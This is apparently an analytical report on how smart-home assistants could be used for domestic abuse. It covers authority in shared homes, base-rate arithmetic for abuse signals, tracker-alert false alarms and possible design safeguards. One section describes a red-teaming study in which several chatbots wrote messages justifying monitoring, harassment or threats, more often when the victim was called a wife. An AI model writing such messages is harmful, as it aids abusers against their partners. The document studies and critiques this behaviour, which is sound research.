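Authority among flatmates comes from what they have agreed. If four flatmates vote to turn off the router at ten, the account holder has authority to do only that. If three of them voted to block only the fourth's phone, it would be hard to say the fourth had consented. In *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024), 118 of 149 people surveyed said they gave the Wi-Fi password to every visitor and had never changed it afterwards. In a home like that, past visitors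 would still have Wi-Fi access that the blocked flatmate's phone did not.

In the last home, a landlord rents out a flat with Wi-Fi included. His authority comes from the tenancy agreement and covers matters such as repairing the router. It does not cover how the tenant spends the evening, and cutting off a service that the rent pays for would probably breach the agreement. The tenant might have consented by reading and signing a clause that allows it, although a person with nowhere else to live may sign almost anything. Landlords do keep this kind of control. The study of shared homes describes a home where the landlord owns the smart thermostat and has administrative rights over it, and participants in *Strangers in the Room* worried about what landlords could do with such rights.

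The table gives a rough reading of each signal in the six homes. The entries are judgements, and nobody has measured them.

| The other person | Requester is elsewhere | Requester hides the rule | Only this person loses access | Requester restores it after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child of eight | Ordinary | Odd, mostly harmless | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Child of 17 | Ordinary | Hard to justify | Fairly ordinary | Talking has probably failed |
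| Parent with dementia | Common among carers | Sometimes kind, still a concern | Ordinary | Unclear, as he may forget the rule |
| Partner | Weak evidence | Worrying | Worrying | Very worrying |
| Flatmate | Weak evidence | Unfair | Unfair unless agreed | A dispute, possibly bullying |
| Tenant | Nearly always the case | Possible breach of contract | Possible breach of contract | Probable breach of contract |

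### Owning a device and having authority over a person

All six requesters can block the phone because they administer the router, but administering the router doesn't give them authority over the person using the phone. The father has authority over his eight-year-old's bedtime because he is her parent, whereas the husband has none over his wife's.

One person can also own the devices while another administers them. The man with dementia may have bought every device in his house, but his daughter runs the account. A 15-year-old may administer his family's whole system because he is the only one who can make it work, but he has no authority over his parents.

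Geeng and Roesner's *Who's In Control?* (2019), an early study of how one person comes to run a shared system, called this person the "smart home driver". *On the Principle of Accountability* summarises the study as finding that the driver is usually a man and gains power as the others come to rely on him. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022), a review of research on home networks, describes connected homes as mirroring existing power relations, such as those between parent and child, while giving drivers access to more functions than other people have.

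Later research uses different names for much the same division. *We Just Use What They Give Us* distinguishes "pilot" users, who introduce new functions to the home, from "passenger" users, who do not. A survey and interviews suggested that this arrangement is common in homes with several users. The interviews also suggested that the home comes to reflect the pilot's values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their own lives. This can happen without bad intentions, as when one person sets everything up because they enjoy it or have the patience for it, and the other eventually can't change the heating schedule.

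The choice of app can determine which partner is able to change a routine. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) studied how people manage homes that need several apps. In a talk on the paper, a participant is quoted as saying that his wife can't change a routine if he adds it in one particular app. He may have chosen that app for convenience, but the settings would be the same if a husband chose it to stop his wife from changing the routine.

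Administrators can also use their control to protect other people. The domestic workers whom He and colleagues interviewed in the UK could generally choose which devices to have in their own homes, how to set them up and whom to record, and they used this control partly to protect visitors. But in many households men managed the settings and permissions, while the devices more often collected data about women. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a long-running study in Jordan, found that smart homes reinforced unequal relationships in which women and foreign domestic workers had less power.

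*AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), based on 23 interviews, calls people "passive users" if they cannot control a device or see the data it gathers. The term applies equally to an eight-year-old, a tenant and a wife, so an assistant that knows only who has which permissions can't tell how the people are related.

The division also weakens consent. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) cites research showing that people who live with a voice assistant but didn't set it up understand less about what it collects than the person who did. A passenger who agrees to a door alert may not know that the system keeps a history. The same paper cites a study that found nannies were often the people parents wanted to watch and the least likely to have a say in how the devices worked.

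European data protection law puts some limits on an owner, but its reach also depends on the setting. The General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". *On the Principle of Accountability* explains that the EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. The court refused it for a home camera that partly filmed a public space, and applied the regulation to cameras in the shared parts of an apartment building. In the apartment case it said that whoever runs the cameras must consider whether filming only at night, for example, would be enough. A landlord with a camera in a shared hallway would have to ask himself that question. A husband with a sensor on an inside door has a better claim to the exemption, so his wife may get less help from this law than a tenant would. (The exemption would spare him some duties, but it wouldn't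 give him any right to monitor her.)

### How chatbots respond to abuse of a "wife" and of a "stranger"

A husband has no authority over his wife in principle, but software may still treat his requests as if he does. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested whether chatbots are more willing to help justify digital abuse when the victim is a partner. The preprint has not yet passed peer review.

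Each prompt asked for a short message, in the abuser's own voice, telling a woman why his behaviour towards her was justified. The researchers varied four features:

- The relationship had five levels: married or living together, long-term partner, former partner, someone he was dating, and stranger.
- The behaviour was one of four: misusing intimate images, tracking or monitoring, persistent sexual harassment, and threats.
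- The history of consent also had four levels. The woman had never agreed, had agreed in a different situation, had withdrawn her consent, or had talked about related matters without being clear.
- Her resistance ranged from silence, through a mild and then a plain refusal, to blocking him or consulting a lawyer.

Combining the features gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 320 scenarios, and five wordings of each make 1,600 prompts. On 21 December 2025, Lyu and colleagues gave all 1,600 prompts to each of six systems, using the default settings and a new conversation for each prompt. They counted an answer as a non-refusal if it contained the justification, even if the system added a warning.

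Mistral Small 2512 refused none of the prompts, DeepSeek Chat refused 0.2%, Qwen 3 Next 80B 0.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 0.9%. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%. The relationship between the two people can make a visible difference only in ChatGPT and Claude, because the other four systems wrote the message for nearly everyone.

| Relationship in the prompt | ChatGPT 5.2: non-refusals out of 320 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: non-refusals out of 320 |
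|---|---|---|
| Married or living together | 49 | 30 |
| Long-term partner | 61 | 13 |
| Former partner | 7 | 7 |
| Dating | 14 | 3 |
| Stranger | 11 | 1 |

Of Claude's 54 non-refusals, 37 concerned monitoring, including all 11 that came without a warning. ChatGPT's were spread across monitoring, harassment and threats. Lyu and colleagues suggest that Claude treated monitoring as a neutral technical matter. The wording may have contributed, because their sample phrases for the other three behaviours refer to a lack of permission, a request to stop or a threat, while the one for monitoring refers only to the woman's location and accounts. If Claude was reacting to words that sound harmful, a home assistant that works the same way could miss an abusive request for a door alert, which contains no such words.

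ChatGPT wrote 82 of the messages when the woman had only fallen silent and 9 when she had clearly said no, but 36 when she had taken the stronger step of blocking the man or going to a lawyer. The victim was a partner in 33 of those 36.

To isolate the effect of the relationship, the researchers then built 300 pairs of prompts for each system. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they called the woman an intimate partner, such as "my wife" or "my girlfriend of ten years", or someone less close, such as "a stranger" or "an acquaintance from work". ChatGPT had 4.4 times as many non-refusals with the intimate label as with the other label, and Claude had 10.8 times as many.

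Those multiples are only approximate. Lyu and colleagues drew more of the pairs from types of scenario that had already produced non-refusals, and they don't report how many prompts of each kind the systems answered. They argue that the sampling did not bias the comparison, because their statistical test uses only pairs in which the two answers differed. But most of the earlier non-refusals involved partners, so this choice of scenarios could have inflated the multiples. The direction of the effect is better supported, because the first part of the study used equal numbers of prompts for every relationship, and Claude's count of non-refusals was 30 for wives and live-in partners and one for strangers.

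The researchers also tested two remedies. When they put a short preamble about EU law on violence against women before one prompt from each scenario, the six systems together refused 1,918 of 1,920 times. When they criticised an answer afterwards, every system admitted the harm, but in a new conversation on the same day Claude again wrote 52 of its 54 messages and ChatGPT 137 of its 142. The study included no innocent requests, so it cannot show how many of those the preamble would block.

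### Should the word "wife" lower suspicion?

Lyu and colleagues argue that an intimate label should never make a system more likely to help with conduct the other person has not accepted. They draw on the legal scholar Elizabeth Schneider, who wrote in 1991 about "the violence of privacy", arguing that courts and police treated the home as private and so needed more reason to intervene there than elsewhere. Lyu and colleagues think chatbots show a similar pattern without any legal doctrine behind it. They offer two possible causes, which their study can't separate. Training text may mix ordinary and abusive talk between partners, or words like "wife" may carry associations with reconciliation and legitimate authority.

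On the other hand, a model given only a man's request to see where a woman is should probably treat it as less suspicious if she is his wife. People constantly mention their spouses, to plan a birthday or apologise for a row, and nearly all of them mean no harm. Many couples also choose to share their phone locations with each other, whereas hardly anyone has agreed to let a stranger follow them.

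That argument works when the request leaves out whether she agreed, because the relationship label is then useful for guessing. When the request says she objected, the guess is no longer needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 requests mentioning a wife is abusive. Suppose also that one in ten abusive requests says she objected and asks for help justifying the behaviour to her, compared with one in a million innocent requests. A request that does both is then about 100 times more likely to be abusive than innocent, even though very few requests mentioning a wife are abusive.

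Half of the prompts are explicit that the woman never consented or that she withdrew her consent, and these account for 26 of Claude's 54 non-refusals and 86 of ChatGPT's 142. The rest describe earlier consent that no longer holds, or a vague history. Not refusing is slightly more excusable for the mildest prompts, in which the history is unclear and she has only gone quiet. But every prompt includes some sign of resistance and a request for a message that would wear it down. A novelist or a counsellor might have a good reason to want such a message, but that reason would apply to the stranger version too, so it doesn't explain the gap.

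The results don't measure how an assistant handles device commands. The systems wrote messages and had no locks or routers to operate, and the prompts included facts about consent that household requests leave out. For example, "Turn off the Wi-Fi at 10pm" doesn't mention a relationship that could be varied. Newer versions of the six systems may also behave differently, and the study was only in English.

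The label may even have the opposite meaning in a home. "Don't let a stranger open the garage" is an ordinary security request, while "don't let my wife open the garage" is an exclusion that needs explaining. Similarly, people buy doorbells to be alerted to strangers at the front door, but an alert for one's wife monitors an adult who lives there. An assistant that relaxed at the word "wife", as ChatGPT and Claude did in the study, would be less cautious when it should be more cautious. Whether any of them would do so with a real lock is unknown because no one has tested it.

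### Misstating the relationship

A better-designed assistant might treat the word "wife" as a reason to be more careful with requests about locks and less careful with requests about birthday plans, but it would still depend on the requester to use the word. Alshehri and colleagues discuss a proposal for devices to ask at setup whether other people live in the home, and point out that this relies on the honesty of the owner, who may be the threat. Questions about the relationship have the same problem, whether the assistant asks them at setup or later.

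A man who wants his wife offline at ten can change one word and say that the phone belongs to his son. He can also describe her as a lodger who has moved out, or as confused and liable to wander. The assistant can't check these claims, except perhaps against a voice or an account that he set up himself. A survivor may need to lie too. She may call her husband a former flatmate when she removes his access, because he might read the command history before she has left.

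## How often the signals would flag legitimate users

No published study seems to measure how often presence, secrecy, persistence, exclusion or the relationship between two people would mark ordinary home commands as suspect. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for smart-home assistants that run on language models, reviews several earlier sets. HomeBench covers valid and invalid instructions, SmartHome-Bench and SmartBench cover anomalies and safety, and SimuHome simulates a home over time. The review does not describe any of them as testing whether one resident is using the assistant to control another. "Keep the garage locked" is a valid instruction even when it strands somebody, so an assistant that obeyed it would presumably score well.

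Alshehri and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had paid no attention to techniques for helping victims recognise abuse in smart homes. Some researchers have since tried to detect abuse on phones. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AID, an Android program that looks for signs of a partner going through someone's phone. AID flags an event only if the person holding the phone seems to be someone other than its owner and also seems to be doing something an abuser might do, such as changing a password or reading private messages.

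In a controlled study with 27 people, AID, which checks both who is using a phone and what they are doing, flagged 7.0% of harmless events. Methods that check only who is using the phone flagged 18.1%, and methods that recognise only what the person is doing flagged 78.0%.

The same combination would be less useful in a home. AID relies on an outsider using the phone, but the person who gives an abusive home command is often the account holder, who is supposed to give commands. Yang and colleagues also say that AID does not infer people's relationships or intentions, which are the facts a home assistant most needs.

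Without measured error rates, nobody can say how well any of the signals would work, but simple arithmetic shows how good a signal would have to be.

### The share of flags that are right

The calculation needs three numbers:

- b is the base rate, the share of requests that are abusive.
- s is the share of abusive requests that show the signal.
- f is the share of legitimate requests that show it, which is the false-alarm rate.

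Out of N requests, Nb are abusive, and the signal flags Nbs of those. The other N(1 − b) are legitimate, and the signal flags N(1 − b)f of them. The share of flags that are right, p, is the number of abusive requests flagged divided by the number of all requests flagged. N cancels out, which leaves:

p = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests to cut off Wi-Fi and flags any request that names one person's phone. Assume that 1% of the requests are abusive (b = 1%), and that 60% of the abusive requests (s = 60%) and 10% of the legitimate ones (f = 10%) name one person's phone.

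| | Abusive | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 9,900 | 10,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 89,100 | 89,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 600 of the 10,500 flags, or 5.7%, are correct. The signal is six times as common in abusive requests as in legitimate ones, so it multiplies the odds of abuse by six, but those odds start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 6 to 99. The signal flags a tenth of legitimate requests, and that tenth far outnumbers all the abusive ones.

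The lack of a flag isn't very informative either. Of the 89,500 requests that the signal does not flag, 400 (about 0.45%) are abusive. That is less than half the original 1%, but the assistant still misses two in five abusive requests.

Catching more abusers would not raise the share of correct flags much. If every abusive request named one phone, the signal would catch all 1,000, but only 9.2% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 600 but flagged just 1% of legitimate requests, 37.7% of its flags would be right. So a designer who wants trustworthy flags should look for signals that legitimate users rarely show, even if many abusers don't show them.

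### Requiring two signals

The assistant could reduce false alarms by flagging a request only if it shows two signals. Suppose it also checks whether the requester is restoring a block that somebody else has undone, and that this signal, like the first, appears in 60% of abusive requests and 10% of legitimate ones.

If the two signals are independent, 360 of the 600 abusive requests that name one phone (60%) also restore a block, as do 990 of the 9,900 legitimate ones (10%). If the assistant flags only requests that show both signals, it raises 1,350 flags, and 26.7% of them are right, but it misses 640 of the 1,000 abusive requests. With a third independent signal of the same quality, 68.6% of flags would be right, but the assistant would catch only 216 of the 1,000 abusive requests.

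The two signals are probably not independent among legitimate requests. Those that name one phone are likely to restore a block more often than the rest, because a parent who blocks a child's phone at bedtime will probably restore the block if the child removes it. Both signals come from the parent's authority, so they are evidence of the same fact.

Suppose that half of the legitimate requests that name one phone also restore a block. The assistant then flags 4,950 legitimate requests along with the 360 abusive ones, so only 6.8% of its flags are right. Adding the second check raises that share by about one percentage point, but the assistant misses 240 of the 600 abusers it would otherwise have caught. The second signal multiplies the odds of abuse by 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, rather than by six, as it would if the two signals were independent.

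The signals could overlap among abusers too. If all 600 abusers who name one phone also restore the block, 10.8% of flags would be correct, which is the highest share possible when half of the legitimate requests overlap.

An assistant could instead flag any request that shows either signal. If the signals were independent, it would catch 840 of the 1,000 abusive requests but also flag 18,810 legitimate ones, so 4.3% of the requests it flagged would be abusive.

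A rarer signal might do better. In the invented figures used earlier, one in 20 abusers and one in 500 other people ask to hide a door alert. At those rates, the assistant would flag 50 abusive requests and 198 legitimate ones. About 20% of the flags would be right, but the assistant would miss 950 of the 1,000 abusers.

### When the assumed numbers change

The 1% base rate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The table below shows the share of flags that are correct for a signal that catches 60% of abuse.

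| Base rate (b) | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.0% | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 37.7% | 85.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.7% | 37.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 5.7% |

If abuse is ten times rarer than the designer thinks, the false-alarm rate has to be about ten times lower for the same share of flagged requests to be abusive. When one request in 10,000 is abusive, even if a signal flags only one in every 1,000 legitimate requests, just 5.7% of the requests it flags are abusive. It is hard to think of a feature of a Wi-Fi command that would appear in so few legitimate requests.

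The table also shows why a laboratory test could mislead. If researchers tested the original signal on equal numbers of abusive and legitimate requests, about 86% of its flags would be correct. With the same error rates, only 5.7% would be correct in homes where one request in 100 was abusive. AID's false-alarm rate of 7.0% is good for a prototype, but even if a home detector matched it and caught every abuser, only 12.6% of its flags would be correct at the same one-in-100 rate of abuse.

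### Why surveys and caseloads don't provide a base rate

Connected homes are common enough for even a small false-alarm rate to affect many people. YouGov's *US Smart Home Report* (2024) found that 65% of Americans owned at least one smart home device in November 2023, up from 51% in 2020. But ownership figures give little information about what people ask their devices to do. To estimate f for the Wi-Fi cut-off, a researcher would need to know how many households use parental controls and bedtime schedules, and how often they change them. For the door alert, it would help to know how many families use one to care for someone with dementia.

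People usually quote figures for abuse that are much larger than 1%. According to eSafety, 51% of a representative sample of over 4,500 Australian adults had experienced some form of technology-facilitated abuse. Of those, 37% said it happened in a current or former intimate relationship, or roughly 19% of the whole sample.

The survey covers abuse of widely varying severity through any technology, including phones and social media, at any time in a person's life. *TFA Victimisation Fact Sheet 1* (2022), from ANROWS, the Australian research organisation that published the survey, reports that among women who reported abuse, 31% experienced it repeatedly from the same person, 33% said the abuser tried to control them in other ways, and 26% felt afraid. The figures for men were 19%, 25% and 13%. So most of the people in the 51% did not describe the kind of pattern that coercive control involves,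 although single survey questions could easily miss one.

eSafety also cites a study of women who had experienced coercive control, in which 42% said that their partner had abused or threatened them online, or used technology to control or stalk them. This looks closer to what an assistant needs, but it answers the reverse question. It gives the share of abuse victims whose partners used technology, whereas a base rate is the share of technology requests that come from abusers. Nearly all burglars might carry a torch, and a person buying a torch would still be very unlikely to be a burglar.

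National figures on domestic abuse have a similar limitation, because they count people who suffered any form of it, and most of that abuse may have had nothing to do with a lock or a router. Refuge's *New ONS figures highlight 'epidemic levels' of domestic abuse* quotes figures from the UK's Office for National Statistics in which 18.2% of people aged 16 to 19 and 12.9% of those aged 20 to 24 had experienced domestic abuse.

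Even an accurate count of abusive households would not give the base rate of abusive commands, because some people give far more commands than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 100 of 10,000 households one person uses the Wi-Fi to control a partner, and that each of the 10,000 households makes two legitimate Wi-Fi requests a month, for a total of 240,000 a year.

If 1% of households are abusive, the base rate of abusive requests depends on how each abuser cuts off the Wi-Fi. If each does it by hand every day, there are 36,500 abusive requests a year and the base rate is about 13%. If each does it by hand once a month, the base rate is 0.5%. If each sets up a single rule that runs every night, there are only 100 abusive requests and the base rate is 0.04%, even though the partners lose as many evenings of Wi-Fi as they would to a daily command.

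An assistant should probably also calculate separate rates for different kinds of request. A request to restore a block after an adult has removed it from her phone is presumably abusive far more often than an initial request for a cut-off, so its base rate might be closer to the one in the top row of the table. But nobody seems to have published those rates either.

### What Refuge's referrals count

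The charity Refuge publishes figures that can look like a measure of how much abuse there is. News reports have differed on the period covered by one of them, 829 referrals to its technology and economic abuse team. The Independent gives this as the total for 2025. The News International's *Abusers increasingly use AI and smart devices to control victims, charity warns* gives the figure of 829 women after mentioning a record last three months of 2025, so a reader could easily take it as the number for that quarter.

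The figure of 829 referrals is the total for 2025. Refuge's own statement doesn't give that number, but it says that referrals rose by more than 62% from 2024 and that the last three months of 2025 were its busiest quarter on record. Refuge's *Leading the way* gives 512 referrals for 2024, and 512 × 1.62 is about 829. The figure can't be for a single quarter, because National Technology News' *Refuge Reveals Tech Based Domestic Abuse Referrals Jumped 62pc This Year* (2025) reports that the team had already received more referrals by the end of September than in the whole of 2024. Another 829 would have brought the year's total to over 1,300, a rise of more than 160%.

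The number has since gone up. Refuge counted 967 referrals between April 2025 and March 2026, compared with 542 in the previous 12 months. (Nine months of that period fall in 2025, so the 967 and the 829 mostly count the same people.)

These figures count the people who reached one team. The charity says that the team handles only its most complex cases, so many other survivors of technology-facilitated abuse are not included. But the team also deals with economic abuse, which 43% of the survivors referred in the latest year had experienced, and some of that involved car loans. A rise in referrals could reflect more abuse or greater awareness of the service. The 829 can't be turned into a share because there is no count of ordinary requests to compare it with.

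### False alarms from tracker alerts

Alerts about unwanted Bluetooth trackers provide some real data on a similar problem. People attach these coin-sized devices to keys or luggage so that they can find their belongings with a phone, but a stalker can hide one in somebody's car. AirGuard, an app developed at the Technical University of Darmstadt, warns people when an unfamiliar tracker seems to be travelling with them. By default, it alerts them after detecting the same tracker in three different places over at least an hour.

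Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick (2024), in *Please Unstalk Me*, analysed two weeks of data from 14,739 people who used the app in November 2023. It sent 19,584 alerts to 1,986 of them. Users tapped on only 799 of the alerts and marked 194 or 196 as false alarms (the paper gives both numbers). The researchers also count as false alarms another 770 alerts about trackers that users later told the app to ignore. Users reported finding 12 trackers, ten in cars and two in backpacks.

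Heinrich and colleagues say that they cannot state the false-positive rate precisely. About 95% of the alerts have no verdict, and only the Android version of the app let users report where they had found a tracker. The share of alerts that were right therefore can't be calculated by dividing 12 by 19,584, which gives one in 1,632, or assumed to be 99% because users marked only 1% as false.

The researchers suspect that the false-alarm rate is much higher than users' reports imply. Tile trackers caused 73% of the alerts, although other brands were more widespread. A Tile tracker does not indicate whether its owner is nearby, so the app can't distinguish a stalker's tracker from one on the keys of a colleague who uses the same shop. Tile trackers that caused alerts caused an average of 4.7 each, and the researchers think that people who often meet a tracker's owner get used to the alerts and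 ignore them. They might then also ignore an alert about a stalker.

An earlier study of the app, *AirGuard* (2022), gives a better idea of how many false alarms go unreported. Over six weeks, the app sent 2,494 alerts to 1,325 users, who marked 97 as false. But about 71% of the alerts, or roughly 1,770, came from devices the app identified as Apple products such as phones and laptops. The paper argues that most of these must have been false alarms, because a laptop is impractical to hide in somebody's bag. If so, users reported only a small fraction of the false alarms.

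*BLE-Doubt* (Briggs and Geeng, 2022) tested three simple rules for flagging a tracker as suspicious: it stayed with someone for about ten minutes, it travelled about 300 metres with them, or it did both. All three rules caught the malicious trackers but produced too many false alarms. This fits the parents' example, because the two signals overlap. A friend's tracker on a shared train journey stays nearby for a long time and travels a long way, so requiring both signals removes few false alarms.

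Waiting longer before sending an alert can reduce false alarms, but it also delays the real ones. *AirGuard* describes a test in which someone carried a tracker in a coat pocket. The researchers' own app sent an alert after 35 minutes, while an iPhone took an hour and three quarters and sent its alert just as the person got home. The paper suggests that Apple delayed its alerts to avoid false positives. Gerhardt (2024), in *Will Our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?*, asked 25 iPhone users and 25 Android users to take one of Apple's trackers home. All 25 users of one phone system got alerts, but only 14 of the 25 users of the other did. Most alerts came after people had arrived home, by which time a stalker might know where they lived.

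The same tradeoff would apply to a home assistant. If it waited a week to see whether the husband gives his wife a new garage code, it would raise fewer false alarms, but she might be stuck at home that week.

False alarms about trackers also upset some people. Heinrich and colleagues surveyed 5,253 people, nearly all of them AirGuard users, and about 20% said a false alarm would make them feel anxious or unsafe, rising to 28% among people who had been stalked before. About 65% of all respondents said false alarms would not affect them. The paper concludes that users would rather have false alarms than miss a real tracker, but only 14% of respondents said something like that. AirGuard users had also chosen to install an app that warns about stalking, whereas a father who wants his children offline at ten has not asked to be checked for signs of abuse.

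False alarms are in some ways easier to identify with trackers, because the alert goes to the possible victim, who can search her car and may find a physical object that settles the matter. A home assistant would flag a Wi-Fi command while dealing with the possible abuser, and there would be no hidden object to find. If researchers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate from 19,584 tracker alerts, a company would probably find it even harder to calculate one from its home assistant's flags.

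### Who gets the false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 10% is an average across all legitimate requests, and some groups give commands that look like control much more often than others. The table below divides the 99,000 legitimate requests from the worked example by group. The numbers are again invented, but the false alarms still total 9,900.

| Who makes the request | Requests | Flagged | Share flagged |
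|---|---|---|---|
| Parents restricting a child | 30,000 | 7,500 | 25% |
| Carers | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| Survivors protecting themselves | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 66,500 | 1,300 | 2% |

Parents receive most of the false alarms because they make so many of the requests. Each one is probably a minor interruption, perhaps a question that they answer in a few seconds, but a parent who gets the question every night may look for a way to turn it off. Heinrich and colleagues cite an Australian study which found that many parents track their children's locations with apps, and that 95% of them said the children knew. If parents are equally open about Wi-Fi rules, a signal based on concealment would flag few of them, while one based on monitoring or restriction would flag many.

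Carers make fewer requests, but wrongly flagging one could be more serious. If an assistant delayed a door alert to check whether a daughter had her father's consent, he could walk out on a cold night without her knowing.

The invented 60% rate is the same for survivors and abusers because a survivor who hides a door alert or locks out a former partner may show all the signals that an abuser shows. An assistant could make its rule strict enough to flag hardly any parents and still be unable to treat survivors differently from abusers.

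A company could truthfully report that its assistant flagged only 10% of legitimate requests overall, even if it flagged most of those from survivors. To find out, the company would need a separate rate for each group. That would require knowing which users are survivors, and many survivors have good reason not to tell the company.

### Deciding when a flag is worth acting on

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if a mistake costs little and the harm is serious. People put up with smoke alarms that go off because of toast. The rule is to act when p times the harm prevented is greater than (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If H is the harm that the action prevents when the flag is right, and C is the cost when it is wrong, then the assistant should act when:

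pH > (1 − p)C

The worked example has 9,900 false alarms and 600 correct flags, or 16.5 false alarms per correct flag. Acting on the flag is therefore worthwhile only if H is more than 16.5 times C. With two independent signals, H has to be more than only 2.75 times C, because there are fewer false alarms for each abuser caught. With the overlapping signals that parents show, H has to be more than 13.75 times C, which is hardly better than using one signal.

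No single threshold is right, because H and C depend on what the assistant does. Asking a question inconveniences a legitimate user much less than refusing, so the assistant can reasonably ask on weaker evidence than it would need to refuse.

H is also easy to overestimate, because it measures only the harm the action prevents, which may be a small part of the harm the abuser causes. Suppose that losing the Wi-Fi for an evening is 1,000 times as bad for a victim as answering a question is for a parent. If the question stops only one abuser in 50, because the rest lie, then H is 20 times C. That is just enough to justify the question when the base rate is 1%. If the base rate is 0.1%, there are 166.5 false alarms for each correct flag, and the question isn't worth asking.

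C should be an average over everyone who is wrongly flagged. Suppose a refusal causes one unit of trouble for most people, five for carers and 100 for survivors. The 9,900 false alarms in the table then cause 42,800 units of trouble, an average of about 4.3 each. Survivors receive 3% of the false alarms but bear 30,000 of those units, or 70%. A designer who thought only about annoyed parents would set C at one unit and make the assistant refuse far too readily.

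The rule also assumes that acting on a correct flag helps the victim. If the abuser would probably punish her for the assistant's action and leave her worse off, H is negative, and the assistant should not take that action even when it is certain the request is abusive.

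## What an assistant can do when a signal appears

Suppose a man asks a home assistant to block his wife's phone from the Wi-Fi at ten every night and to make sure she can't undo the block. The request shows two signals of abuse, since it singles out one adult and takes away her override. It could still be innocent. She may have asked him to do it because she keeps reading the news until two in the morning and doesn't trust herself to leave the block on.

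The assistant could carry out the command, carry it out with a safeguard, ask a question, tell the wife, decline part of the request or refuse all of it. These responses run roughly from least to most interference with the requester, although telling the wife can be more dangerous for her than a refusal. Because most flags are wrong, an assistant needs much stronger evidence for the responses that interfere more.

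### Carrying out the command, with or without a safeguard

Simply complying doesn't burden a legitimate user, but it doesn't hinder an abuser either, so the assistant can become the abuser's tool. Complying is still reasonable for a bare "turn off the Wi-Fi at 10pm", because the request contains no evidence against anyone and hesitation would mostly inconvenience parents. Complying at once is also right when a delay could hurt somebody, as with a door alert for a father who wanders at night. Simply complying is much harder to justify when a man wants to lock his wife out of the setting, because a safeguard could reduce the harm with little effort.

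As a safeguard, the assistant can set the block but let the wife override it from her own phone. The same override would defeat a bedtime rule for an eight-year-old, so the assistant needs to know whether the phone belongs to an adult, and the requester could lie about that. An override also does little for a woman who is too frightened to use it.

The assistant could also give the block an end date. If the block expired after 30 days unless the account holder renewed it, a parent would have to confirm it about 12 times a year. A house with ten such rules would need about 120 confirmations a year, and most people would soon approve them without reading. Expiry therefore makes sense only for rules that restrict a person. It would be a bad default for a survivor's door alert, which she needs to keep working.

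The third is a visible notice. At ten o'clock the wife's phone could show that a schedule has turned off her Wi-Fi, so she doesn't spend the evening restarting the router. Existing notices are often less informative. Stephenson and colleagues describe Drop In, the intercom feature on Amazon's Echo speakers, which opened with a quick chime and green lights but did not announce who was dropping in. They found no industry standard for such notices in 2023.

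The main objection to safeguards is that an abuser will remove them, as people have done with Bluetooth trackers. After Apple made its AirTags emit a warning sound, sellers began offering ones with the speaker disabled. Tile, another maker, introduced a scan for unknown trackers in 2022 and, a year later, a mode that hides a tracker from the scan. But to use that mode, customers must provide identification and agree that Tile may share their details with the police if it suspects stalking. Stephenson and colleagues suggest a similar approach more generally, with protections on by default and hurdles for anyone who wants to turn them off.

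A home assistant could similarly make removing another adult's override a separate step. Some abusers would take that step, but this second, more specific decision would be better evidence than the original command.

Unlike the heavier responses, safeguards also work without a signal. If every restriction on an adult comes with an override and a notice, the assistant doesn't have to judge anybody and can't raise a false alarm. An abuser who sees the notice has no particular reason to think his partner complained. Safeguards affect every household, so the burden they add has to be small.

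### Asking a question

A question takes a legitimate user a few seconds to answer, and it works best on honest mistakes. The man who turns off the heating from an airport because he thinks the house is empty would be glad of a chance to reconsider. The assistant could ask, "Should this go ahead if somebody is at home?" It could ask this every time, whether or not anyone is there, so that the question itself would not reveal where his partner is. (He might still work it out from whether the heating goes off.)

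The objection to asking questions is that a deliberate abuser can lie. If the assistant asks about the block, he will say that his wife knows about it and that she needs her sleep. The questions do almost nothing to stop him, and he learns from them what to say next time. They can also hurt a survivor, who may have to choose between lying and leaving the truth in a conversation history that her partner can read.

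A user can lie about his reasons for a command. The assistant can partly get around this by asking how the device should behave, which is harder to lie about because a false answer gives him the wrong settings. For example, it can ask "How long should this last?" or "Should she be able to turn it back on?" If he says yes to the second question, she keeps her override. If he says no, he has explicitly asked for the most worrying part of the command.

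An assistant that asks too many questions is tiresome. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared two systems in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*, using 50 household tasks, some clear and others ambiguous enough to need a question. SAGE, an earlier system that plans and acts one step at a time, completed 42.86% of the clear tasks without bothering the user unnecessarily, while their own system completed 71.43%. Both handled 75% of the ambiguous tasks correctly, so the newer system asked fewer needless questions without missing more of the necessary ones.

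The system avoids unnecessary questions by checking the state of the home before it acts. If someone says "turn on the lamp" in a bedroom where one of the two lamps is already on, the system turns on the other. If both are off, it asks which one. This method is sensible for lamps, but the state of the home doesn't include whether a wife agreed to a block on her phone, so an assistant can't use it to decide when a question about consent is unnecessary.

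### Telling the affected person

The assistant could message the wife about the new rule instead of relying on her husband's account. If she asked for the block, the message is redundant. If she didn't, it ends the secrecy and lets her object or find another way to get online. The message wouldn't help much if her husband had already told her about the rule to intimidate her.

Some legitimate users would be harmed much more, above all survivors who have secretly set an alert for a violent partner's arrival. An assistant that automatically told everyone about every rule would endanger these survivors, who are among the people it is trying to protect.

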